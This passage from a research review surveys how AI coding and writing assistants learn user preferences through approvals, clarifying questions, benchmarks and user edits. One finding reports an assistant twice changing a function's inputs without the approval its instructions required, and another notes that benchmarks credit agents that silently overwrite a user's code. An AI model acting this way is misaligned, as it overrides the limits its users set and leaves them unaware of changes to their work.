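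The earlier conversation may not explain all of the improvement, because agents that received it also had different general instructions, including a warning against using the interaction commands too often. The four models being tested also served as the judges, although five volunteers who rated a small sample broadly agreed with them. The tasks involved general tool use, so the results may not apply directly to programming.

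### Learning how much autonomy to take

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals and denials. Of the 21 programmers they surveyed, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. A fixed permission setting can't easily express either preference.

Hedwig's software first checks each proposed action against strict rules, such as never writing to a certain folder. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1 from 13 features, including the size and type of the change, the model's confidence and the developer's earlier decisions about similar actions. In their demonstration, the score had three possible outcomes:

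- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead silently.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead, and Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

Every decision by the developer slightly changes the weights used to calculate the score. The assistant becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about an important file after three denials. The developer can also withdraw trust in the assistant for one part of the code without erasing the trust it has earned elsewhere.

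Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 changes. Hedwig learned from three replays of 20 invented decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, while Claude Code received the same preferences as written rules. An LLM judge decided which changes the assistant should ask about.

| Developer | Agent | Needed questions asked | Unneeded questions asked |
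|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code twice changed a function's inputs without the approval its instructions explicitly required. Hedwig caught both changes but kept interrupting the permissive developer, partly because its designers wanted to keep some checks for everyone. The comparison leaves out Claude Code's standard permission prompts, which don't depend on the developer's preferences.

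Each result comes from a single run, and no real developers took part. By the paper's definitions, some of the learned weights also moved in the opposite direction to what the developers wanted. The cautious developer's decisions made Hedwig more lenient towards risky types of change, and the permissive developer's made it stricter, though other features may have compensated.

### Offering help that nobody requested

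Proactive assistants offer help before the user asks for it. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added such a feature to Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it in their normal work for five days. The assistant displayed a small notice offering advice on code quality, which the developers could open, dismiss or ignore.

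Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers of help that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear request to the assistant. After declining one of the assistant's edits, they opened only 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One developer compared the offers that followed a declined edit to advertising. A commit is a natural break, when many developers are ready to review their work. However, the type of help also differed, and people who have just rejected an assistant's work may not want more of it at any time.

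Developers may open an offer without finding the advice good, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to the code in these suggestions, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. Kuo and colleagues see the faster response as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand, but developers may also have asked about harder problems than the assistant raised.

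The participants wanted different amounts of initiative. One wanted a review after every commit. Another disliked having to dismiss the notices and wanted the assistant to open the chat automatically after a failed edit. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred an assistant that responded to the state of their work, compared with 47% for a more persistent version.

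Good timing helps little if the assistant misjudges what the developer wants to do. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, recorded 1,246 developers for three days and had models predict their next goal from edits, commands and other actions. The best model working from these records alone was right 13.6% of the time. An agent that could also search the project was right 35.6% of the time, but the agents averaged 23 tool calls per prediction, which could make the help too late. Help based on these predictions would usually have been aimed at the wrong goal, though newer models may do better.

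The same researchers had a language model simulate each developer's activity. The simulated developers moved steadily from one step to the next, with pauses of about a second. Real developers alternated between rapid bursts and pauses of tens of seconds, opened irrelevant files and undid their own edits. This difference is a reason for caution about *PrefIx* and *Hedwig*, which both depend on simulated behaviour. Simulated data still had some use in training when combined with real data. Simulated data alone reduced one small model's accuracy from 2.5% to 2.0%, while real data alone raised it to 5.8%. Training on simulated data first and then on real data raised it to 7.6%.

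## Asking questions and following changes during a session

An assistant that can't predict what a user wants can ask. Each question takes the user's time, so the answer should be useful enough to justify it. The assistant then has to follow that answer for the rest of the session, during which the user may also add requests or edit the work directly.

### Choosing a question by its expected information gain

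Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, score each possible question by how much its answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the assistant gives each possible preference *f\** a probability *p*(*f\**), the entropy is

*H*(*f\**) = −Σ *p*(*f\**) log₂ *p*(*f\**)

This is 0 bits if the assistant is certain and 1 bit if it considers two preferences equally likely. For a question *q* with possible answers *a*, the expected information gain is

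EIG(*q*) = *H*(*f\**) − Σ *p*(*a* | *q*) · *H*(*f\** | *q*, *a*)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain after the question, averaged over the answers the user might give.

Suppose an assistant has found a bug and thinks the Python developer is equally likely to want a local fix or a restructured module. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three questions the assistant could ask.

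| Question | Chance of "yes" if the developer wants a local fix | Chance of "yes" if the developer wants restructuring | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I change anything outside this function? | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Should the code be easy to maintain? | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Should I name the new variable "total"? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

Either answer to the first question makes one of the preferences 90% likely, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The assistant already knows the answer to the second question. It can't predict the answer to the third, but that answer has nothing to do with the size of the fix. A method that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would rate the first and third equally. In a test on film preferences, Choudhury and colleagues found that such a method did no better than telling the model to ask something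 informative.

A question also provides less information when the assistant is already fairly sure of the developer's preference. If the assistant starts 90% confident that the developer wants a local fix, the first question provides only 0.21 bits.

The formula ranks questions but doesn't determine whether the assistant should ask one. If a one-line fix for the bug would satisfy the developer whatever the answer, even a question that yields a full bit of information would waste their time.

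BED-LLM has a language model generate a list of possible user preferences, since the model doesn't start with one. The system removes any preference that contradicts the user's earlier answers, has the model propose several questions, estimates how a user with each preference would answer them, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In the game 20 Questions, this raised success by an average of 37.4 percentage points over directly prompting the model to ask. With animals as the targets, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93%. It reached 70% when GPT-4o chose among the candidate questions without this calculation. A language model gave all the answers in these tests, and none of the tests involved code or prose.

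Some evidence suggests that people also value questions with higher expected gain. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one annotator compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing their scores. In 153 pairs, the annotator judged the question with the higher expected gain to be better at narrowing the possibilities.

### Generative elicitation

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice of having a language model ask users about their preferences in ordinary language. They call the method generative active task elicitation. They told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that build on the conversation so far, without explicitly calculating information gain. They tried open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the user to judge.

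In the experiments, 388 people spent up to five minutes specifying what they wanted by one of several methods, and GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases. One of the three tasks concerned a software requirement, namely which e-mail addresses a program should accept as valid. The other two concerned which articles to recommend and when it is ethical to steal bread.

In six of ten comparisons, the questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user, and participants found answering them no more demanding than writing. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in every task, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

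In the e-mail task, predictions were slightly worse with the users' written paragraphs than with no information from the user. This may be noise, but Li and colleagues also noticed that some people's rules didn't match their decisions. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". The same could happen with an instruction file, because the developer writes a rule before seeing the cases it will apply to. A question such as "Should I accept this address?" shows the user a case first.

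The questions didn't seem to change what people wanted. Participants who answered them made decisions similar to those of participants who wrote a paragraph. This differs from the experiments in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's opinions.

### Training models to ask useful questions

Standard training can discourage assistants from asking questions, because raters or reward models usually score a single response, and a question doesn't complete the task by itself. Researchers have tried rewarding questions based on the later responses they make possible.

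Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model on simulated conversations about everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak. The training repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 sees a task and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal answer for that user.
2. The model being trained sees only the task. It holds ten conversations of up to three questions each with another model that plays the user.
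3. The system keeps the conversation that makes the ideal answer most probable, according to the original model.
4. The original model trains on the questions from the best conversations, and the result is used in the next round.

After two rounds, the trained model's answers beat the original's on 72% of tasks. Training on questions alone made the model worse at answering, and Andukuri and colleagues warn that such a model may end up only asking questions. They prevented this by also training it on answers from the previous round. Some of the information it gathered was not specific to the user, since replies from a different invented user also made the ideal answer more probable, though by less.

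Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward any response that helps the rest of the conversation, whether or not it is a question. For each response *m*, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the system scores the result:

reward(*m*) = average over simulated futures of (task success − length penalty + judge's rating)

The length penalty discourages text that the user would have to read or write, and an LLM judge rates how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks about details such as which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A reward for the immediate response would favour the original model's reply because it looks more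 complete, but simulating two or three further turns favours the trained model's.

Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In simulated coding conversations, training raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to as much as 14.0%, while prompting the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. On documents, training raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a target article, from 32.2 to as much as 38.5. Word overlap doesn't make clear how much better the documents suited anyone's taste.

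More direct evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

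The trained model did not entirely avoid this problem. On a separate test of ambiguous questions about a text, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered directly in only 72% of the clear cases, down from 90%, and asked for unnecessary clarification in the other 28%.

### When a bug report is vague

Coding benchmarks usually give the agent a detailed bug report, so it has little reason to ask questions. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ambig-SWE, a benchmark with vaguer reports. A language model rewrites each report, keeping its purpose but replacing specific details with general ones. A simulated user has the original report and can reveal the missing details if the agent asks. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun,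 Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach.

Sun and colleagues trained agents to find the functions that needed changing. They scored each agent by F1, which is high only if the agent finds most of the right functions and includes few wrong ones.

| Bug report | Could the agent ask? | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | No | 64.5 |
| Vague | No | 44.1 |
| Vague | Yes | 56.3 |

By asking questions, the agent recovered about 60% of the performance it lost when the reports became vague. The paper's introduction attributes the whole difference between 44.1 and 64.5 to interaction, but its results section shows that the 64.5 came from precise reports.

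Before training, the model asked questions about only half of the vague reports, and being able to ask didn't improve its score. After training, it asked about all the vague reports and still rarely asked about precise ones.

The training reward depended on both success at the task and the effort each question required of the user. If the user could answer every question from the original report, the agent gained 0.05. It lost 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for one that would require the user to do further work, such as inspecting the code. Without this part of the reward, the agent asked more and more of the two penalized kinds of question.

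The simulated users had 20 possible preferences about the interaction, such as wanting the agent to ask all its questions at the start. In training, the agent also gained or lost reward depending on whether it followed 12 of these preferences. When Sun and colleagues removed this reward, the agent gradually began to ignore such preferences. Its compliance with a request to use JSON, a structured data format, fell from about 100% to 30% during training.

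GPT-5 found the right functions almost as well as the trained agent (55.8 versus 56.3), but only 37% of its sessions counted as easy for the user, compared with 76% for the trained agent. The training therefore mainly improved how the agent worked with the user. When the agent also had to repair the code, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague reports but fell slightly on precise ones, from 55.8% to about 53%.

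Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to try the agents. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. They considered the number of questions about right in 79% of sessions with the trained agent. However, it asked them more high-effort questions than the other models did, and some participants found its questions excessive or generic. Training with a simulated user had evidently not fully prepared the agent for what real people find tiresome. ToM-SWE, a related system for coding agents, keeps a model of the user between sessions, which could reduce repeated questions.

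### Users who have no preference yet

All of these training methods rely on simulated users who know what they want. Real users may not. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that an assistant should often help people form a preference before trying to elicit it. They distinguish three cases:

- The user already has a preference, such as a price limit, and a question is enough to elicit it.
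- The user will recognise what they like when they see it, so the assistant should show examples.
- The user lacks the knowledge to choose, for instance between two fabrics, so the assistant should explain the difference.

They tested this idea by asking 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and 44% needed both at some point. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. They counted any stated preference as a success, so the study doesn't show whether these preferences would last.

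Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users who can form some preferences only with the right kind of help. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then recommends five items, and succeeds if the user picks the target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when the user was still forming them.

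GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could elicit every preference, and 27.7% when users needed examples or explanations to form some of them. The median number of explanations was zero for all five models tested. The models did show examples, but often described only features the user had already mentioned. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%.

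The benchmark's design makes some of this drop inevitable, because its users can't answer certain questions however well the agent phrases them. It covers shopping and film and book choices, not code or prose, so its percentages don't apply to coding or writing assistants, though the distinction probably does. A programmer who has never used pytest can't say whether they prefer it to unittest, but might be able to after seeing the same test written in both. A writer may be unable to answer "How formal should this be?" but able to choose immediately between two opening sentences.

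### Forgetting preferences in a long conversation

Suppose the writer says that notes should be in bullet points, discusses an article with the assistant for an hour, and then asks for notes on it. The earlier request may still be in the model's input, but the model has to recognise that it applies now. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests this with a benchmark called PrefEval, which contains 3,000 pairs of a preference and a relevant question, across 20 topics. The benchmark presents preferences in three forms, because people may imply what they want without saying it.

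In PrefEval, a benchmark from early 2025, models often failed to recognise and apply users' preferences in long conversations. Fine-tuning on the benchmark helped, even in conversations longer than those used for training. The results are best treated as a baseline, since today's models are much better at using long inputs.

Choudhury and colleagues found a related problem with GPT-4o, which increasingly made guesses that contradicted earlier answers as a game of 20 Questions went on. When they turned off the step that removes such guesses, the model's success rate with animals fell from 93% to 25%. A writing assistant could similarly check each draft against a list of the preferences the user has stated so far.

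Newer models still seem to have trouble using earlier answers. In CoShop, 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. The model may not have forgotten these preferences, since it often asked whether something was a strict requirement or only a strong preference, but users still had to go over them again.

### When the user edits the code

Users can also change the work themselves while an agent is busy. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users made changes in 59% of sessions in the *SWE-chat* data. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests how agents respond to such changes.

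For each bug, a separate agent writes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the correct solution. The edits average seven lines. Tan and colleagues keep an edit only if it breaks the reference solution when the two are combined. When the agent being tested reads or changes the relevant code, the system applies the edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's work. It can do this up to three times per task.

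The main experiment covered nine models and 200 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved by four of the models.

| Model | No user edits | Conflicting user edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

On average, success fell by 7.7 percentage points. The interruption itself doesn't explain the drop, because in a control experiment with seven of the models, edits that were consistent with the task changed the average by only 0.1 points. Sending a message without changing the code also had little effect. Tan and colleagues found that the user's conflicting code was still there at the end of 63.3% of the runs that failed on tasks the model had previously solved.

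These results concern correctness rather than taste, because the edits are deliberately wrong and a successful agent has to overrule them. But if the Python developer reverses an agent's renaming of a variable, the agent should keep the old name and probably stop renaming other things. An agent that learned from SWE-Touch to distrust users' edits could become worse at following such preferences. The score also depends only on the final tests, so an agent that silently replaces the user's code gets the same credit as one that explains the conflict first.

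### When the user's requests develop

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in conversations where the user reveals information gradually. In 22 of its 72 bug-fixing tasks, the user raises a second, related problem after the first, and the agent has up to eight turns. The other 50 tasks contain a single problem and allow five turns.

The simulated user also changes between turns in how clearly it describes a symptom and in whether it suggests a correct, misleading or wrong cause, or none. Wu and colleagues based the frequency of these changes on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. In the 13,530 sessions that involved code changes, 53% of users began with a clear symptom and no opinion about the cause. Only 0.72% of sessions had a user who was both clear and correct for five turns in a row, although many sessions had fewer than five turns.

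The best agent depended on the length of the conversation. These are the shares of tasks that three of the 11 agents solved.

| Agent | Within 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 5 turns | Within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

The three agents finish within four tasks of one another, so their final order means little. They differ much more after one turn. A user who wants to hand over a bug and leave might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone willing to stay and answer questions would do about equally well with any of the three.

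UserSWE also gives a score for solving tasks quickly. If the limit is *K* turns and the agent uses *k*, a solved task earns (*K* + 1 − *k*)/*K*. A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code counts as half a turn. With a limit of five, an agent that fixes the bug immediately earns 1.0, one that asks one question and then fixes it earns 0.9, and one that makes a wrong change and then the right one earns 0.8.

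Wu and colleagues reran the 50 shorter tasks with a user who was always clear and correct, to see how much the user's manner matters. GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 with this user and 0.580 with the changing one. Two of the other three agents also did worse with the changing user, but Kimi K3 did slightly better. Tests with perfectly clear users probably make most agents look easier to work with than they are.

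UserSWE keeps the user's preferences the same throughout. It therefore measures whether an agent can follow new information and a second request, but not whether it detects a change in preferences, such as a developer wanting quick fixes in the morning and a careful redesign by the afternoon.

### Steering the output during generation

Once an assistant knows a preference, it usually adds it to the prompt and relies on the model to give it enough weight. Steering methods control that weight directly. One approach compares the model's predictions for the next word *w* with and without the preference description *f*:

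score(*w*) = log *p*(*w* | *x*) + γ·[log *p*(*w* | *x*, *f*) − log *p*(*w* | *x*)]

If γ is 0, the description has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is the same as ordinary prompting. Higher values strengthen the description's effect. Suppose that adding "informal with friends" raises the probability of "cheers" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "regards" from 0.4 to 0.3. With ordinary prompting, "cheers" is then 1.3 times as likely as "regards", but with γ = 2 it is about 3.6 times as likely. The system has to calculate two predictions for every word, and too high a value can make the text exaggerate the preference.

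Another approach changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as formal and informal e-mails, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. Adding the resulting vector to the activations during generation pushes the output towards one style. Changing the vector's size or sign adjusts the strength or direction of this push within a session, without retraining.

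StyleVector (2025) calculates a vector for each user by comparing that person's texts with a model's neutral versions. Its evaluation used writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, not code. Steering a model with such a vector may suit a general quality such as tone better than a precise rule. An assistant can state the rule "use pytest" in a few words, and a stronger push towards words associated with pytest wouldn't guarantee a working test.

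## Inferring preferences from users' edits

An assistant can compare what it wrote with the user's finished version to see what changed, but a preference is only one possible reason for a change.

### Edit distance as a cost

Gao and colleagues call their framework PRELUDE, for "PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits". It repeats the cycle of request, draft and edit for *T* rounds, with *x*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *y*ₜ and *y*ₜ′ as the values in round *t*. With Δ for edit distance, the total to minimise is:

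total cost = Δ(*y*₁, *y*₁′) + Δ(*y*₂, *y*₂′) + … + Δ(*y*_T, *y*_T′)

Suppose the assistant drafts "I would like to meet on Friday" for a friend, and the writer changes it to "Let's meet Friday". Counting each word as one token, the writer deletes "I", "would", "like" and "on", and replaces "to" with "Let's". That makes five changes, the fewest possible. If the writer had to make the same edit in ten e-mails, the total would be 50 changes. An assistant that learned from the first edit could keep the total at 5.

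The measure doesn't reflect how much a change matters. Changing "Friday" to "Thursday" scores 1, even if the wrong day would have spoiled the plan, while deleting a 40-word closing paragraph scores 40, although the writer can do it in a second.

### CIPHER step by step

Gao and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and learns only short descriptions in ordinary language. Each round has seven steps:

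1. The user makes a request, and the system converts its context *x*ₜ into a vector.
2. The system searches its memory for the *k* past contexts with the most similar vectors and retrieves the description stored with each.
3. If *k* is more than 1, a language model condenses these descriptions into one, *f*ₜ. If *k* is 1, the system uses the single description as it stands. In the first round, *f*ₜ is empty.
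4. The language model writes *y*ₜ from the context and *f*ₜ.
5. The user edits *y*ₜ into *y*ₜ′, and the system calculates the edit distance.
6. If the distance is greater than a tolerance δ, the language model compares the two versions and infers a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise, the system keeps *f*ₜ.
7. The system stores the resulting description with the context's vector.

The prompt in step 6 instructs the model to write a short phrase about the user's general writing style and formatting, and to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". This should make the model less likely to store a corrected date as a preference, but could also lead it to overlook an unusual habit.

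The tolerance is there because a user who leaves a text unedited may still have a preference. A writer who doesn't edit a set of notes probably left them alone because they were already in bullet points, as the writer prefers. Gao and colleagues point out that a model asked to explain the lack of edits would answer that the user has no preference. Storing that answer would weaken a correct description of the writer's preferences the next time they asked for notes.

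CIPHER instead treats untouched text as confirmation of *f*ₜ, which can also be wrong, because some people evidently leave a text alone when it is merely good enough. In the first study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Their edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers abandoned their planned measure, edit size, and recorded only whether each writer had made an edit.

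Small edits cause a similar problem. With a tolerance of one token, CIPHER would rightly ignore a corrected date, but it would also ignore a change from "regards" to "cheers", which reflects a preference it should learn.

### The experiments of 2024

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing e-mails from notes, for 200 rounds each. The documents came from five kinds of source in the first task and four in the second, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, the preference was for brief bullet points with Wikipedia pages and for playful stories aimed at young children with news articles. The assistant wasn't told which source a document came from.

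GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first checked whether the text satisfied the hidden preference, and edited the text only if it did not. When Gao and colleagues skipped the first stage, GPT-4 edited every text, even those that already satisfied the preference.

The table shows the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs. All the methods that retrieve past cases used the MPNet model to find them.

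| Method | Summaries | E-mails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, inferred again every round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, but the model first states the preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, one retrieved description | 33,926 | 10,781 |
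| CIPHER, five retrieved descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Oracle: the assistant receives the hidden preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Using one description for every kind of document made summaries worse than not learning at all, because a style that suits one source forces extra edits on the others. CIPHER reduced editing by about a third, from 241 tokens per summary to 165, but the oracle needed only 33. Running CIPHER took about 300,000 tokens over the 200 summaries, compared with 800,000 for putting past edits in the prompt.

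The most common failure was in step 6, where the model often inferred only some of the user's preferences. It tended to miss brevity and second-person narration. CIPHER also carried preferences from one source to another. By round 193, its description for research abstracts included bullet points, which were not part of the hidden preference for abstracts.

The e-mail results are harder to explain. Only about 25% of the descriptions that CIPHER retrieved came from the right kind of document, which is what random choice among four sources would give. Yet the amount of user editing fell by two-thirds, and the resulting descriptions were closest to the right hidden preference in 47% of rounds. Random retrieval should have produced about 25% on that measure too, so at least one of these measurements is probably unreliable.

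A small test with people supported the ranking of the methods. In 11 of 15 pairs of summaries, most of the seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that puts past edits in the prompt. Three people also edited a mix of 20 texts to fit preferences that Gao and colleagues gave them, rather than their own. CIPHER's texts needed about twice as much editing as the oracle's (211 tokens against 98).

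These figures are for GPT-4 in 2024. A current model would probably infer more from each edit, so the figures remain useful mainly for comparing methods.

### PROSE and the case against the benchmark

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) kept CIPHER's stored descriptions but changed how the assistant infers them. CIPHER makes one guess per edit. The paper's method, PROSE, tests each guess by writing a new text from it, comparing it with the user's text and revising the description, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and checks each part against several of the user's earlier texts. An LLM judge scores how strongly each text supports the part, from −2 to 2, and PROSE drops parts with a low average score. This removed descriptions that fitted only one passage, such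 as "include personal details about characters".

They also criticised PRELUDE as a test:

- Edit distance is a poor guide to whether a text follows a preference. They had GPT-4o summarise an article about hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a single sentence. The two haikus were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from the sentence.
- The simulated user's yes-or-no judgement can't distinguish a text that satisfies 65% of a preference from one that satisfies all of it.
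- Many of the hidden preferences overlap or describe what a model does anyway. Four of the five for summaries ask for something short, brief or concise, and one for e-mails asks for clarity.
- The assistant's draft influences the edit. In one example, the assistant wrongly used a question-and-answer format for a user who wanted a text for young children. The simulated user simplified the words but kept the questions, although it used none when it wrote the summary from scratch.

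The last point also applies to real assistants, which could mistake their own format for the user's preference.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore built another benchmark, PLUME, in which the user and the assistant complete each task separately. The hidden preferences are more distinctive, such as writing in the style of old-timey radio, and an LLM judge scores how well the text follows each one. The user doesn't edit the assistant's draft, so PLUME tests learning from writing that the draft hasn't influenced. A real assistant gets such writing only when the user writes without its help.

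On a scale where 0 is the score without any description and 100 is the score with the true description, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE 73. Most of this gap came from better prompts, since a version of CIPHER with PROSE's prompts scored 61. Checking descriptions against several texts added less than two points. Putting the user's earlier texts in the prompt scored 84, and adding PROSE's description to them scored 88. PROSE's description takes up about a tenth as much space in the prompt as the texts do, but inferring it took about six times as many tokens as the one-step version.

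### Training a model on edits

CIPHER and PROSE change only the prompt. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues develop a theory of how to train the model itself. They observe that one edit provides three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model being trained assigns to output *y* given input *x*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) the probability that the original model assigned to it.

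- **A corrected example.** Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the edited version by maximising the average of log π(*y′* | *x*).
- **A preference pair.** The user preferred *y′* to *y*, so DPO can maximise the average of log σ(β log[π(*y′* | *x*)/π₀(*y′* | *x*)] − β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)]). The number β controls how closely the model stays to the original.
- **A cost.** A second model *g* learns to predict the edit distance *c* by minimising the average of (*g*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)². Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to minimise the expected value of *g*(*x*, *y*) + β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)], where the second term penalises drifting from the original model.

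When a writer shortens a drafted invitation to "Let's meet Friday", supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write that sentence, and direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it more likely to do so relative to the longer draft. The number of edits shows that the draft needed five changes, but not which ones.

The best method depends on how people edit. Supervised fine-tuning works well if users keep editing until the text is what they want. If they stop halfway, the model learns to produce half-corrected text, and the error bound that Misra and colleagues prove does not fall to zero however much data there is. DPO needs only the direction of the change, so partial edits do less harm, but the data must cover enough of the outputs that the trained model might produce. Learning from cost is most attractive when the cost is easy to predict and the original model already gives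 good outputs a reasonable probability.

The proofs for the first two methods rest on what Misra and colleagues call the balance equation. If *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that a user changes *y* into *y′*, and π\* is the ideal model, then

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

For example, if the ideal model is four times as likely to write the short invitation as the long one, users must change the long one to the short one four times as often as the reverse. Under this condition, edits behave like ordinary pairwise comparisons, which justifies using DPO. The theory also assumes that users always have some chance of producing the best version.

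The ideal model depends on how much users are expected to edit its outputs, so outputs they leave alone count as good. This theory does not distinguish a writer who accepts stiff e-mails for lack of time from one who likes them.

Misra and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two combinations of them on adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' tasks. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited e-mails. One simulated user edited for every hidden preference and another for only a random selection each time, but all the tests used the first user. The table gives the average edit distance as a share of the draft's length. This share can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

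| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, full edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning improved summaries a great deal when the edits were complete but hardly at all when they were partial. Combining the two objectives produced by far the best summaries but did not improve e-mails with partial edits.

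The method in the last row keeps the three trained models separate and chooses one each round. It picks the model with the lowest value of

average cost so far − α√(log *t* / *N*)

where *N* is how often it has used that model. The second term is larger for models it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing them. This method was never the best in any column, but neither combination fell more than about 0.16 behind the best result on average, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO. The pattern held when a different language model played the user in the tests.

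DPO and the added objectives tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off such repetition in every method's output before scoring, so the table makes these models look more usable than they were. They did not run the cost-based method, whose theoretical version is impractical to compute, or test any method with real users. The training also used far more edits than one person is likely to provide soon, so it suits a team or user base better than an individual.

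### Edits that don't express a preference

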